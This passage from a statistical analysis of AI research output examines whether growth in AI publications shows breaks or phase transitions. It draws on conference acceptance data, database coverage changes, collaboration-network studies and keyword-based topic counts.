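Monthly data can precisely locate the midpoint of a gradual change, so a precise date is not evidence of a sudden one. In statistics, economics and astrophysics, the same search placed the knot between late 2024 and mid-2025 or slightly earlier, and Contaldi describes the change as a "gradual steepening". That description is plausible, but the fitted model contained only sudden bends. Confirming it would require comparing that model with one that has a smooth transition.

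### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

Some forecasters expect the growth of research to slow as it approaches a limit. A logistic curve provides both a ceiling and an inflection date, but early data barely constrain either. Its logarithm is

ln N(t) = (ln K − g·t₀) + g·t + ln(1 − N/K).

Without the last term, this is ordinary exponential growth, and the data determine only the combination ln K − g·t₀. A ceiling twice as high, with an inflection date one doubling time later, gives the same value, so only the last term can distinguish the two cases. For a field at a tenth of its ceiling, the count is about 10% below the exponential, compared with 5% if the ceiling were twice as high. That difference is within the usual scatter, and a slightly different estimate of g would hide part of it, even though the two inflection dates are eight years apart at 9% annual growth.

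Epidemics pose the same problem on a scale of weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled Covid-19 in Spain. In their model, a lockdown can either stop the epidemic or only reduce its exponential growth rate. The curve of active cases bends in both cases, so a bend alone does not mean that a peak is coming. A logistic curve cannot represent the second outcome because it assumes a ceiling.

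A model of Spain's COVID-19 epidemic, fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, gave a 26% probability that the lockdown would bring about a peak at all. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Even with artificial data that had no noise or gaps, data from the growth phase still fitted a wide range of futures, and adding more days did not always narrow that range.

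In other outbreaks, estimates settled only after the turning point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that the estimated final size converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports similar delays for SARS in Toronto in 2003, where turning points became detectable 5 to 10 days after they happened. For the wave with a turning point on 24 May, the estimated size was 223 cases with data up to 25 May, 271 with data up to 29 May, and about 249 from 2 June onwards.

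For science as a whole, the 2021 paper *Growth rates of modern science* describes the logistic curve predicted by Price as more plausible in principle than unlimited growth, but finds little sign of such a curve in its data. For all publications, the single logistic curve has a BIC of 2,206, worse than the exponential's 2,019. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic is slightly better, at 3,331 against 3,346. The better-fitting segmented models show no recent slowdown either.

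These results are evidence against a ceiling close to the present level of output, but they do not rule out one ten or twenty times higher. Price's argument about resources may therefore be right, even though we cannot yet tell from the publication record when growth would reach a ceiling.

A similar dispute concerns AI itself. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a human, an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading systems and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They minimised errors in the raw task length, which gives the latest systems most of the weight, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of task length.

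METR kept adding systems to its chart until May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the complete chart still shows an exponential increase, which is hard to reconcile with an inflection eleven months earlier. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for basic abilities and one for reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the chart ended too early to test the model.

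The choice of curve matters most for long forecasts. Chen and colleagues compared forecasts of monthly computer science submissions one year ahead. The average error was 8.5% for a trend with a fixed break and 9.9% for a trend whose growth gradually fades. When extended to 2035, their three trend models predict between 0.34 and 1.74 million new papers a year. Accuracy over one year is weak evidence about which curve will hold over the nine years to 2035.

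### Counting years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measured abruptness without fitting a break. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation:

1. Choose a linear or exponential trend for the data before the new point, and calculate its average rate.
2. Work out how many years that trend would have needed to produce the progress since the previous point.
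3. Subtract the years that actually passed.

For example, if a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The project calls a discontinuity substantial if it is ten years or more, large if it is a hundred or more, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. *I. The search for discontinuities* reports ten large and five moderate robust discontinuities in 37 technological trends. The researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain discontinuities, so these numbers do not measure how common they are.

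The measure needs a model of the old trend but not of the break, so it requires no knot, estimate of the new growth rate or later data. It also has no explicit model of noise, so it gives no p-value and the researcher must judge whether the result is robust. The lack of a noise model matters most for slow trends, because in a series that grows 1% a year, an ordinary random deviation of 10% equals ten years of progress.

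The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier trend used for comparison, as the count of mathematics papers on arXiv shows. Contaldi counted 3,945 in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026, excluding papers also listed under computer science. At the previous growth rate of 7.3% a year, that increase would have taken 10.4 years instead of one, which makes the discontinuity 9.4 years, just too small to count as substantial. With a linear trend of about 270 additional papers a year, the discontinuity would be 15 years. With the exponential trend but January–September totals, which rose 43.6%, it would be about 4 years.

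The faster a trend is already growing, the larger a jump must be to count as a discontinuity. The ICLR conference's excess of 14,000 papers amounts to only about one year of progress, because the earlier trend was growing 54% a year.

The measure also cannot distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one between two data points. If growth rises from 10% to 23% a year, as in the OECD's figures, each later year brings as much progress as about 2.2 years at the old rate. With annual data, this gives a discontinuity of 1.2 years at each point, and after two such points AI Impacts would normally start a new trend. With one data point every ten years, the same growth would appear as a discontinuity of nearly 12 years. A gradual acceleration within that decade would get the same score if it ended at the same count.

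## When a change counts as a phase transition

A phase transition is more than an abrupt change. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that major topics in AI research go through "topical phase transitions", staying marginal for years and then surging across several conferences within one to three years. They borrow the term from physics, where it has a precise meaning.

### Control parameter and order parameter

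A phase transition in physics involves two quantities. The control parameter, such as temperature, drives the change, and the order parameter measures how far the system has reorganised. At a critical value of the control parameter, the order parameter changes abruptly. In iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how strongly the atoms line up with one another. Iron has no magnetisation of its own above about 770°C and acquires one as it cools below that temperature.

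Kadanoff (2009) describes two forms of phase transition in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition, such as the magnetic transition of iron, the order parameter rises from zero without a jump, but the rise begins abruptly at the critical value of the control parameter. The two forms resemble a level shift and a slope change, except that the horizontal axis is the control parameter rather than time.

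Networks have a continuous transition that a short calculation can reproduce. Suppose that links join pairs of people at random in a very large population. The control parameter is k, the average number of links per person, and the order parameter is P, the fraction of people in the largest connected group. A person is outside that group only if none of their links leads into it, which has probability e^(−k·P). Therefore

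P = 1 − e^(−k·P).

For k up to 1, the only solution is P = 0, and everyone belongs to a tiny group. Above 1, a second solution appears, in which P is 18% at k = 1.1, 58% at k = 1.5 and 80% at k = 2. If k rises slowly and steadily, the largest group stays negligible for a long time and then quickly grows to include most of the population.

Strictly speaking, phase transitions occur only in infinite systems. In a finite system, the order parameter rises steeply but smoothly, and Kadanoff describes how the rise is steeper in larger systems. Researchers can therefore look for a transition by comparing systems of different sizes.

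The idea also works outside physics if someone can name the two quantities. For example, Lancaster University's *Phase transition (or shift)* describes how people who move two limbs in alternation suddenly switch to moving them together when the speed of movement, the control parameter, reaches a critical value.

### Signs that other fields look for

Ecologists face a similar problem when a lake or a fishery changes suddenly. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) list five criteria for a critical transition, the ecological counterpart of a first-order transition:

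1. The series shifts abruptly.
2. Positive feedback drives the shift.
3. The external driver changes only gradually.
4. The system has two or more distinct stable states.
5. The system shows hysteresis, a dependence on history: returning the driver to its earlier value does not undo the shift.

Other mechanisms meet some of these criteria. For example, a sudden step in the driver can produce an abrupt shift between two states without any critical point. People often attribute a break in AI research output to a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT. If they are right, the break came from a sudden cause rather than a gradual one reaching a critical value.

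Early-warning signals rest on the idea that a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a critical point. If x(t) is the deviation from the normal state, a simple model is

x(t + 1) = ρ·x(t) + shock,

where ρ is the fraction of a deviation that remains one period later. Slower recovery means a larger ρ, so successive deviations become more alike. They also become larger, because their variance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − ρ². If ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the variance increases 2.7-fold even though the shocks are no bigger.

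Early-warning signals are unreliable. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that the signals can precede gradual changes, and that transitions triggered by a large shock come without warning. In some models, recovery even speeds up before a transition. O'Brien and colleagues found four critical transitions among 18 series of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Most early-warning signals did no better than chance.

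A yearly publication count can show very few of the signs:

| Sign | What an analyst would need | Could a yearly count show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shift | Little noise around the date | Only if the shift is large |
| Slower recovery | Several shocks, with many observations during each recovery | No |
| Rising variance | 30–50 observations for each estimate | Hardly |
| Distinct stable states | A series that settles at certain levels | No, if the count keeps growing |
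| Hysteresis | A driver that rises and then falls back | Only if, say, funding fell and recovered |

A rise in variance is hard to detect in ten years of annual data. If the data are split into halves, the variance around the trend would have to increase more than sixfold to be significant at the 5% level. Monthly counts provide enough observations, but the analyst must first remove growth and seasonal variation, and a poorly chosen trend can make the variance seem to rise.

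The count also lacks a control parameter. Calendar time cannot serve as one, because we cannot tell from a date which condition reached a critical value.

### When separate groups join into one network

Collaboration between researchers provides a better candidate for an order parameter. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) looked for the moment when a field's separate groups join into one network. They studied eight fields, among them string theory, quantum computing, research on prions, and cold fusion, a claimed form of nuclear fusion that no one has reliably demonstrated. An earlier project report, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), describes the method:

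1. Collect the field's papers and link every two authors who have ever written one together.
2. Calculate the average number of links per author, which serves as the control parameter.
3. Calculate the fraction of all links that lie in the largest connected group, which serves as the order parameter.
4. Repeat this as the field grows.

In most of the fields, links increased faster than authors. In string theory, for instance, when the number of authors doubled, the average number of links per author rose by about 28%. Once this average passed a critical value, the largest group of linked authors grew from a small fraction of the network to most of it. Cold fusion had 871 publications and 1,637 authors, but it never went through this change, and its average number of links per author did not rise.

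Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) extended the work to nine fields in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*. They estimated that quantum computing reached its critical point, when its network began to join up, at 171 authors, string theory at 915 and nanotechnology at 1,460. By the end of the data these fields had 7,518, 25,022 and 333,990 authors, so each reached its critical point with less than 4% of its final number. For much of the period, the number of new nanotechnology authors per year grew roughly exponentially. That yearly count would give little sign of the reorganisation, and a search for the date when such a field "took off" would probably return a year much later than the critical point.

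The analogy with physics is imperfect. The critical value is always 1 link per author in the random network, but it ranges from 1.65 to 4.01 across fields, and the researchers read it off the data for each one. Part of the difference probably arises because a paper with five authors gives each of them four links without connecting them to anyone else. The network also keeps every link ever made, so it can't show whether a field would split up again if collaboration declined. Joining up also isn't enough to identify a breakthrough. The 2008 report notes that much larger collections, such as the whole of arXiv, can go through a similar transition without being a single field.

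Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the result on more cases. They used a program to sort 189,000 physics papers on arXiv by their wording and built networks for 50 topics. In 22 of the topics, separate groups joined into a loose chain and then into a dense network. Some of the others stopped at the loose chain or never formed a large group. Networks built from randomly chosen papers developed very differently, so sampling alone does not explain the pattern.

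Some of the apparent sudden growth might come from when the record starts. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* warns that the largest group can seem to grow dramatically in a database's first years because earlier collaborations are missing. The data are then filling in a network that already existed. Citron and Way's data begin in 1992, and one of their clearest transitions is in research on magnetic materials, a much older subject. Their comparison with randomly chosen papers does not remove this problem, because random selection breaks up old communities as well as new ones.

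### Topics at five AI conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban use no network and name no control parameter. They extracted keywords from the 80,814 papers in the five-conference series, merged some variant names, and counted the papers on each topic. They contrast two topics that surged with one that they consider smooth. Dividing their counts by the yearly totals gives each topic's share:

| Topic | Earlier year | Papers | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
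|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2022 | under 340 | under 4% | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models | 2022 | about 128 | 1.5% | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2017 | 138 | 5.6% | 1,202 | 6.1% |

Diffusion models generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, and reinforcement learning trains systems through rewards.

The contrast between the topics is the best evidence for the claim. All three counts come from the same conferences, so growth in the conferences cannot explain why two topics' shares rose so much. Reinforcement learning grew 8.7-fold while the total grew 8.1-fold, so its share hardly changed. Language models also spread to computer vision. The CVPR conference had no papers on large language models before 2020, but by 2025 they were among its ten most common topics over the whole period.

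The mix of topics changed quickly, but this does not show that it passed a critical point. Khanbayov and Kurban neither run a break test nor fit a smooth model for any topic. They write that reinforcement learning has no "statistically identifiable inflection point", but they report no test for one, and they also say its growth accelerated in 2024–2025.

Fast exponential growth from a small base would look much like a phase transition. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword through 2022, then 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. A topic that began with 6 papers in 2017 and grew 122% a year would reach 340 in 2022, 755 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The actual count for 2023 is 25% above this curve, which is a small difference for a new topic in a single year.

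The counts before 2022 would help show whether growth sped up sharply, but Khanbayov and Kurban's text gives only an upper limit of 340. If the keyword already appeared in 200 or 300 papers a year around 2020, growth did speed up sharply. Counts that high are plausible because "pre-trained language models" were already a topic at the language conference ACL and peaked there in 2021.

The number of papers on diffusion models rose from 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. Annual growth fell from 491% to 124% and then 24%, so the increase was not exponential. A logistic curve through the first three counts gives 1,972 for 2025, about 6% below the actual count. The same curve gives 15 papers in 2021 and 2 in 2020, which agrees with the finding that the topic was practically absent before 2021. A curve with three parameters will often fit four points well, so this is weak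 evidence that the growth was logistic. But the fit shows that a smooth process with no critical point can produce the surge.

Some of the rise in papers on language models also comes from relabelling. At ACL, the label "large language models" went from 5 papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, nearly a 90-fold increase. "Pre-trained language models" declined over the same period, and Khanbayov and Kurban say that the newer label absorbed it. The 90-fold figure therefore exaggerates the change in research. The count for all five conferences is less affected by relabelling because it includes any keyword containing "language model", and it still rose at least 11-fold. Even this count can grow without a change of subject when researchers working on translation or dialogue start describing their systems as language models. Measuring that effect would require reading a sample of papers from each year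 and classifying them by what the researchers did.

### The early-warning rule

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether the publication record gives advance notice of a surge. Their rule flags a topic that meets four criteria:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the preceding three years.
2. It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest yearly steps.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
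4. It had between 5 and 300 papers in the year.

They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied the rule to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A topic "exploded" if its count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The rule flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them exploded, a precision of 27%. In all, 30 topics exploded, so the recall was 63%. Since 13.5% of topics exploded, a flagged topic was about twice as likely to explode as an average one. Flagging 71 topics at random would have had about a 0.0001 chance of catching 19 or more that exploded, assuming topics are independent.

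The test results are probably not fully independent of one another. Khanbayov and Kurban's lists treat "agent", "agents" and "LLM agents" as separate keywords, and their popularity ranking lists the singular and plural of "large language model" separately. One surge can therefore count as several successes, or one disappointment as several failures. The test was also not completely blind. The thresholds came from earlier data, but Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four criteria after examining five cases, including diffusion models, large language models and the graphics technique 3D Gaussian splatting, all of which surged after 2021. Their choice of what to measure was therefore based partly on the period used for the test.

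The definition of an explosion is also easy to meet, because steady growth of 44% a year triples a count in three years. Khanbayov and Kurban say that the threefold threshold does not depend on the field's overall growth, but the five-conference total grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025, so a topic needed to raise its share of papers by only about a third. Federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many places, grew 2.5-fold and counted as a failure.

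The held-out test supports the modest claim that new topics which have recently grown fast and spread across conferences are more likely to keep growing. This would also be true if growth were smooth. Comparing the full rule with a simpler one that flags the 71 topics with the fastest recent growth could show whether it adds anything. Despite its name, the rule does not test for slower recovery or rising variance, the signals that would indicate a critical point.

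Applied to 2025 data, the rule flags 126 topics that may explode in 2026–2028, including reasoning, AI agents and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. If the rule's precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will. Khanbayov and Kurban published the list in June 2026, so later proceedings can test the rule more cleanly than past data did.

### Changes in vocabulary

A formal search for breaks in content is possible. Milošević and Perovic (2026) carried one out in *Change-Point Analysis of Textual Data*, using 68,542 abstracts from arXiv's category for machine learning within statistics, from May 2007 to January 2025. They tracked three words: "topic", "cluster" and "learn". For each word and each month k they calculated

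gap(k) = C(k) − [M(k)/M(T)] · C(T),

where C(k) is the number of times the word had appeared by month k, M(k) is the number of words of any kind by then, and T is the last month. The gap compares the word's actual use so far with its expected use at a constant frequency. They combined the three gaps, adjusted for the amount of text on each side of the month, and took the month with the largest result as a candidate break. They then looked for further breaks by binary segmentation.

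The method allows for growth in the number of abstracts. If the number doubled but the mix of words stayed the same, the gap would stay near zero. In simulations where the number of documents doubled about every two years, an older method found a false break in 13.5% of series, against a nominal rate of 5%. The new method's false-break rate was close to 5%.

The search found changes in October 2016, February 2018, November 2020 and December 2022, each with a p-value of 0.001. Milošević and Perovic link these dates to the spread of deep learning, the rise of data science, large pre-trained models such as GPT-3, and the release of ChatGPT, but warn that a matching date is not evidence of a direct cause. The p-values come from resampling whole abstracts, because an abstract that uses "cluster" once is likely to use it again. When the researchers treated every word as independent, all nine candidate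 dates were significant, including five that resampling whole abstracts rejected.

Even the four remaining dates may not mark sudden changes, because a slow drift in word frequencies could also produce several breaks. Three words are a very small part of a field's vocabulary, and other words might give different dates.

A field's content can change while its volume grows smoothly, because new topics can replace old ones without changing the total. The five conferences nearly fit this pattern. On a log scale, their total number of papers showed no significant change in growth at 2022, but over the next three years the share with a language-model keyword rose from under 4% to 19%.

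## Growth in venues, databases and definitions

Conversely, the total can jump while research carries on as before. A publication count depends on how many outlets exist, how much each one publishes, how much of that a database records, and which papers are labelled as AI. An abrupt change in any of these can produce a break in the count.

### A count as a product

The number of AI papers in a database can be written as

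N = V · P · I · L,

where V is the number of outlets that the database covers, P the average number of papers each one publishes, I the share of those papers that the database has indexed, and L the share of indexed papers labelled AI. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln N = ln V + ln P + ln I + ln L.

The growth rate of the count is therefore the sum of the growth rates of its four parts. An invented year shows how this works:

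| Part | Change over the year | Contribution to log growth |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 100 to 104 | 0.039 |
| Papers per outlet | 200 to 206 | 0.030 |
| Share indexed | 80% to 82% | 0.025 |
| Share labelled AI | 10% to 11% | 0.095 |
| Count | 1,600 to 1,932 | 0.189 |

The count rises by 21%, and half of the log growth comes from the share labelled AI. That half may still reflect real growth in AI research, because the share rises both when researchers take up AI and when they relabel existing work. The number of outlets can also grow with or without more research, so only growth in the share indexed is purely an effect of measurement.

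A new outlet can create a level shift on its own. Suppose a field's output of papers grows 10% a year. Half of the papers appear in established outlets and the rest at workshops that the database does not cover. In year 3 a new conference opens, and the database covers it from the start. The conference publishes a tenth of the field's papers, all of which would otherwise have gone to workshops.

| Year | Papers written | Established outlets | New conference | Count | Growth |
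|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | 10% |
| 2 | 2,420 | 1,210 | 0 | 1,210 | 10% |
| 3 | 2,662 | 1,331 | 266 | 1,597 | 32% |
| 4 | 2,928 | 1,464 | 293 | 1,757 | 10% |
| 5 | 3,221 | 1,611 | 322 | 1,933 | 10% |

The conference raises the count by 20% in one step, after which the count grows at its old rate, although research itself stayed on trend throughout. If the conference had started small and grown over several years, the same increase would have looked like a temporary rise in the growth rate. If new outlets kept opening at a steady pace, they would raise the measured growth rate for as long as they did so.

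### How conferences set the number of papers

Large AI conferences usually accept a fairly stable fraction of submissions, so their size depends largely on how many papers they receive. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes that year's acceptance rate as on par with previous years. The table combines the NeurIPS figures with ICML's own figures for its latest meeting (ICML, 2026) and the 2025 ICML figures from MyHuiban's *Conference Information* (2024), a running list of conference statistics.

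| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| AAAI 2025 | 12,957 | 3,032 | 23.4% |
| AAAI 2026 | 23,680 | 4,167 | 17.6% |

Conferences choose what fraction of submissions to accept, so accepted papers don't always grow as fast as submissions. ICML's submissions and acceptances both doubled in a year, but AAAI accepted only 37% more papers when its submissions rose by 83%. A count of accepted AAAI papers would therefore show less than half the percentage growth in submissions.

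*NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports 7,896 main-track papers for NeurIPS 2026 and 5,355 for ICLR 2026. It reports 6,352 for ICML, 200 fewer than ICML's own figure. If NeurIPS again accepted about a quarter of its submissions, it must have received about 32,000. If ICLR 2027 accepted a quarter of the 40,458 papers under review, it would be nearly twice the size of ICLR 2026.

With ICML's own figure, the three conferences published 19,803 papers in 2026, practically the same number as all five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's series published in 2025. This total is 28% above the exponential trend of the same three conferences from 2017 to 2025. The excess falls just short of significance at the 5% level (t = 2.3) because a prediction for the tenth year from nine years of data is so imprecise.

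Space and reviewers can also limit a conference. In-person registration for ICML sold out for the first time in 2026. NeurIPS 2026 took place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, and NeurIPS (2026) attributed the different acceptance rates for workshop proposals in the three cities (21.5% to 25.4%) partly to the number of rooms. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. A conference that reaches such a limit may lower its acceptance rate or restrict submissions, and its paper count would then grow more slowly even if research output did not.

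A new track can increase the number of accepted papers even when submissions do not grow. In 2021 ACL began to publish Findings, a second set of proceedings for sound papers not accepted to the main conference. ACL's *Conference Acceptance Rates* lists 779 accepted papers in 2020. For 2021 it lists 710 in the main conference and 457 in Findings. The main conference shrank by 9%, but the total including Findings grew by 50%, even though submissions fell by about 2%.

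NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks the same year. In 2025 this track considered 1,995 submissions, so at the main track's acceptance rate it would add about 490 papers, or 9%. NeurIPS also lets authors present papers that journals have already published. The 2026 programme has 88 of these, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026). A count that combines journals and conferences includes these papers twice unless it removes duplicates. Journals can also expand without new titles by publishing special issues.

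### What the ACL row includes

Khanbayov and Kurban describe their data as main-track papers only, without workshops or Findings. Their NeurIPS count for 2025 is 5,286, within four papers of the official figure. Their ACL counts are far above ACL's own:

| Year | Khanbayov and Kurban | ACL main conference | Findings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 357 | 302 | – | 55 |
| 2018 | 673 | 381 | – | 292 |
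| 2019 | 1,448 | 660 | – | 788 |
| 2020 | 1,263 | 779 | – | 484 |
| 2021 | 1,849 | 710 | 457 | 682 |
| 2022 | 1,651 | 701 | 361 | 589 |

The main-conference column counts both long and short papers. The 571 papers for 2020 in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* are long papers only. The programme chairs' post, ACL (2019), confirms the figure of 660.

Workshops probably account for most of the difference. The field's online archive, the ACL Anthology, groups everything from one event on a single page. Its page for another conference, *International Conference on Computational Linguistics (2018)*, lists 545 papers in 14 volumes, but only 331 are in the main proceedings. The others are demonstrations, tutorial abstracts and workshop papers. The total is 1.65 times the number in the main proceedings, close to the ratio of 1.77 for ACL in 2018. A program that downloaded everything on ACL's event pages would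 have collected the same mixture. ACL's *2019Q3 Reports* (2019) lists many workshops held alongside the 2019 meeting. The student session, with 71 papers that year, accounts for only a small part of the extra 788.

The difference also changes over time, which affects growth rates more than the size of the difference does. In 2017 it is 55 papers, 23 of which could be from the student session. That leaves few that could be workshop papers, so the row seems to cover the main conference in 2017 and much more from 2018 on. The main conference grew by 26% in 2018 and 73% in 2019, whereas the row grew by 89% and 115%.

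The ACL figures in the published table exaggerate the slowdown that the search found at 2019. The five-conference total grows by 48%, 50% and 17% in 2018, 2019 and 2020 in that table, but by 39%, 40% and 27% with ACL's own main-conference figures.

Another check is to repeat the tests, leaving out one conference at a time. The table gives the F statistic for a slope change at 2019 and the t statistic for a slope change at 2022, both on the log scale.

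| Conference left out | F at 2019 | t at 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | −0.5 |
| ACL | 10.4 | −0.3 |
| CVPR | 11.5 | −0.4 |
| ICLR | 20.7 | −0.8 |
| ICML | 20.2 | −0.8 |
| NeurIPS | 6.8 | −0.1 |

Without ACL, growth slows from 37% to 24% a year in 2019, compared with 45% to 23.5% for all five conferences. F no longer reaches either the threshold of 13.8 for a search over all seven knots or the 11.3 for the narrower search. It also falls below 13.8 if CVPR or NeurIPS is left out instead. The already weak evidence for a slowdown in 2019 therefore depends on which conferences are included.

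The result for 2022 doesn't depend on any one conference. Whichever one is removed, the estimated slope change is slightly negative and well within the noise. Removing ACL also reduces the typical residual from 11% to 7%, so a test on the remaining series could detect a smaller acceleration than a test on the full series.

The two-knot pattern also holds without ACL. Growth is 40% a year up to 2019, 20% from 2019 to 2022 and 28% afterwards, and the ordinary p-value for the second knot is 0.014, about the same as before. The doubtful ACL counts therefore did not cause the pickup after 2022, although the evidence for that pickup remains weak.

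Leaving out one venue at a time reveals a problem confined to one venue, but not a problem that all venues share, such as a change in acceptance policy.

### Changes in the databases

Databases add outlets many at a time. In 2015 the subscription database Web of Science launched the Emerging Sources Citation Index for journals outside its older, more selective indexes, and several thousand journals have joined through it. An analyst who includes this index in recent years but not in earlier ones will count the database's wider coverage as growth in research output.

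OpenAlex replaced Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft stopped updating at the end of 2021. The way new records reach the catalogue therefore changed at the start of 2022, the year in which many people look for a break. This change may not have made the counts jump, but anyone testing for a break at 2022 in OpenAlex data needs to rule it out as the cause.

Database updates can also change the figures for past years. Hung used two downloads of OpenAlex data from the OECD's AI website, one from late 2025 and one from early 2026, and warns that figures for the same year can differ between them. The OECD attributes earlier disturbances to updated snapshots (periodic copies of the whole catalogue) and new data formats. Joining years from two downloads can produce a level shift at the point where they meet. Hung also treats the 2025 figures as provisional because of the indexing delay.

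Missing affiliations affect any count by country. OpenAlex records institutions for only about 51% of AI papers. If better processing raised that to 60%, country counts would rise by 18% on average with no additional research. A world total would change only if it were the sum of country counts, as in Our World in Data's chart. Country shares among papers with known institutions would stay the same only if the newly identified papers had the same mix of countries as those already identified.

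The definition of a series can change while its name stays the same. The CSET series, for example, dropped Chinese-language papers between its 2025 and 2026 versions. Our World in Data's *Number of articles per 1 million people* (2025) describes a series that runs from 2014 to 2022 and includes books and theses. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026) no longer mentions books or theses and warns that many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources.

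Extending the old series, which includes Chinese-language papers, with the new English-only figures for 2023 and 2024 would create a large artificial drop. CSET's count with Chinese-language papers was almost 500,000 for 2021, and the English-only count averages roughly 300,000 a year, so the drop could be around 40%. Using the English-only series throughout avoids this drop but leaves a more gradual bias. When a Chinese research group switches from Chinese-language to international journals, its papers start to count, so the series can grow even if the group publishes no more than before.

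### What counts as AI

Measured growth in AI papers depends partly on when the keyword list was written. A list fixed in 2015 would miss papers that describe their subject only as "diffusion models" and so understate recent growth, while a list written in 2025 may miss the vocabulary of older papers and overstate growth. Hung cites a comparison by Liu and colleagues in which different search strategies for AI papers gave substantially different totals, and no agreed definition exists.

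Classifying papers by topic still requires a boundary, though in a different place. In the data Hung used, a paper counts if OpenAlex tags it with artificial intelligence or machine learning. Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or language processing count only if they also have one of those two tags. If a vision researcher starts to write "machine learning" in abstracts, their papers could start to count even though their subject hasn't changed.

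The CSET series has a related weakness because CSET trained its classifier on arXiv subject tags, which authors choose when they post a paper. The classifier therefore reflects what those authors considered AI at the time of training. If CSET retrains the classifier on newer tags, the totals for past years can change too.

Even a classifier with constant error rates can distort measured growth. Suppose a database holds 20,000 AI papers, growing 20% a year, and 980,000 other papers, growing 4%. The classifier finds 90% of the AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

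1. In the first year it flags 18,000 AI papers and 9,800 others, or 27,800 in total.
2. A year later it flags 21,600 and 10,192, so the count has grown by 14% instead of 20%.
3. The false positives grow more slowly and gradually matter less. Between the ninth and tenth years the count grows by 18%.

The measured growth rate rises from 14% to 18% although AI research grew at 20% throughout. This alone could produce a statistically significant acceleration in a long series with little noise. Hand-checking a sample of papers from several years would reveal the problem, because the proportion of false positives would fall from 35% towards 12%.

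### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

A repository can also change what it accepts. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The moderators were receiving large numbers of such papers, many apparently written with language models.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, searched the titles of arXiv computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 for words such as "survey", "review", "overview" and "taxonomy" and found 10,063 papers. They describe a turning point around 2022–2023 but report no break test. The count is approximate because the search would include a study of code review and miss a survey with a title containing none of the search terms.

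That is about 2,000 papers a year on average. Even 5,000 in 2025 would have been less than 4% of that year's 136,823 new computer science articles. Blocking all of them would lower the monthly count by less than its typical deviation from trend. Blocking position papers would lower it further, but some of the blocked papers will return once a journal or conference accepts them. The monthly count will probably dip slightly from November 2025 and then partly recover.

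The rule has a larger effect on narrower series. A count of survey papers should fall sharply in November 2025, but the fall would not be evidence that people are writing fewer surveys. A test on monthly data can include a level-shift term for that month, and arXiv's limit on submissions per person needs a similar adjustment.

### Remedies and their limits

A fixed panel, a set of venues held constant over the period, prevents new outlets from adding to the count. It does not stop the chosen outlets from growing or adding tracks, and some of them may not have run every year. One of the five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' data did not meet in the first year, so an analyst would have to drop it or start the series later. People also choose panels from venues that are prominent today, which tend to be the ones that grew fastest, so a panel can grow faster than the field.

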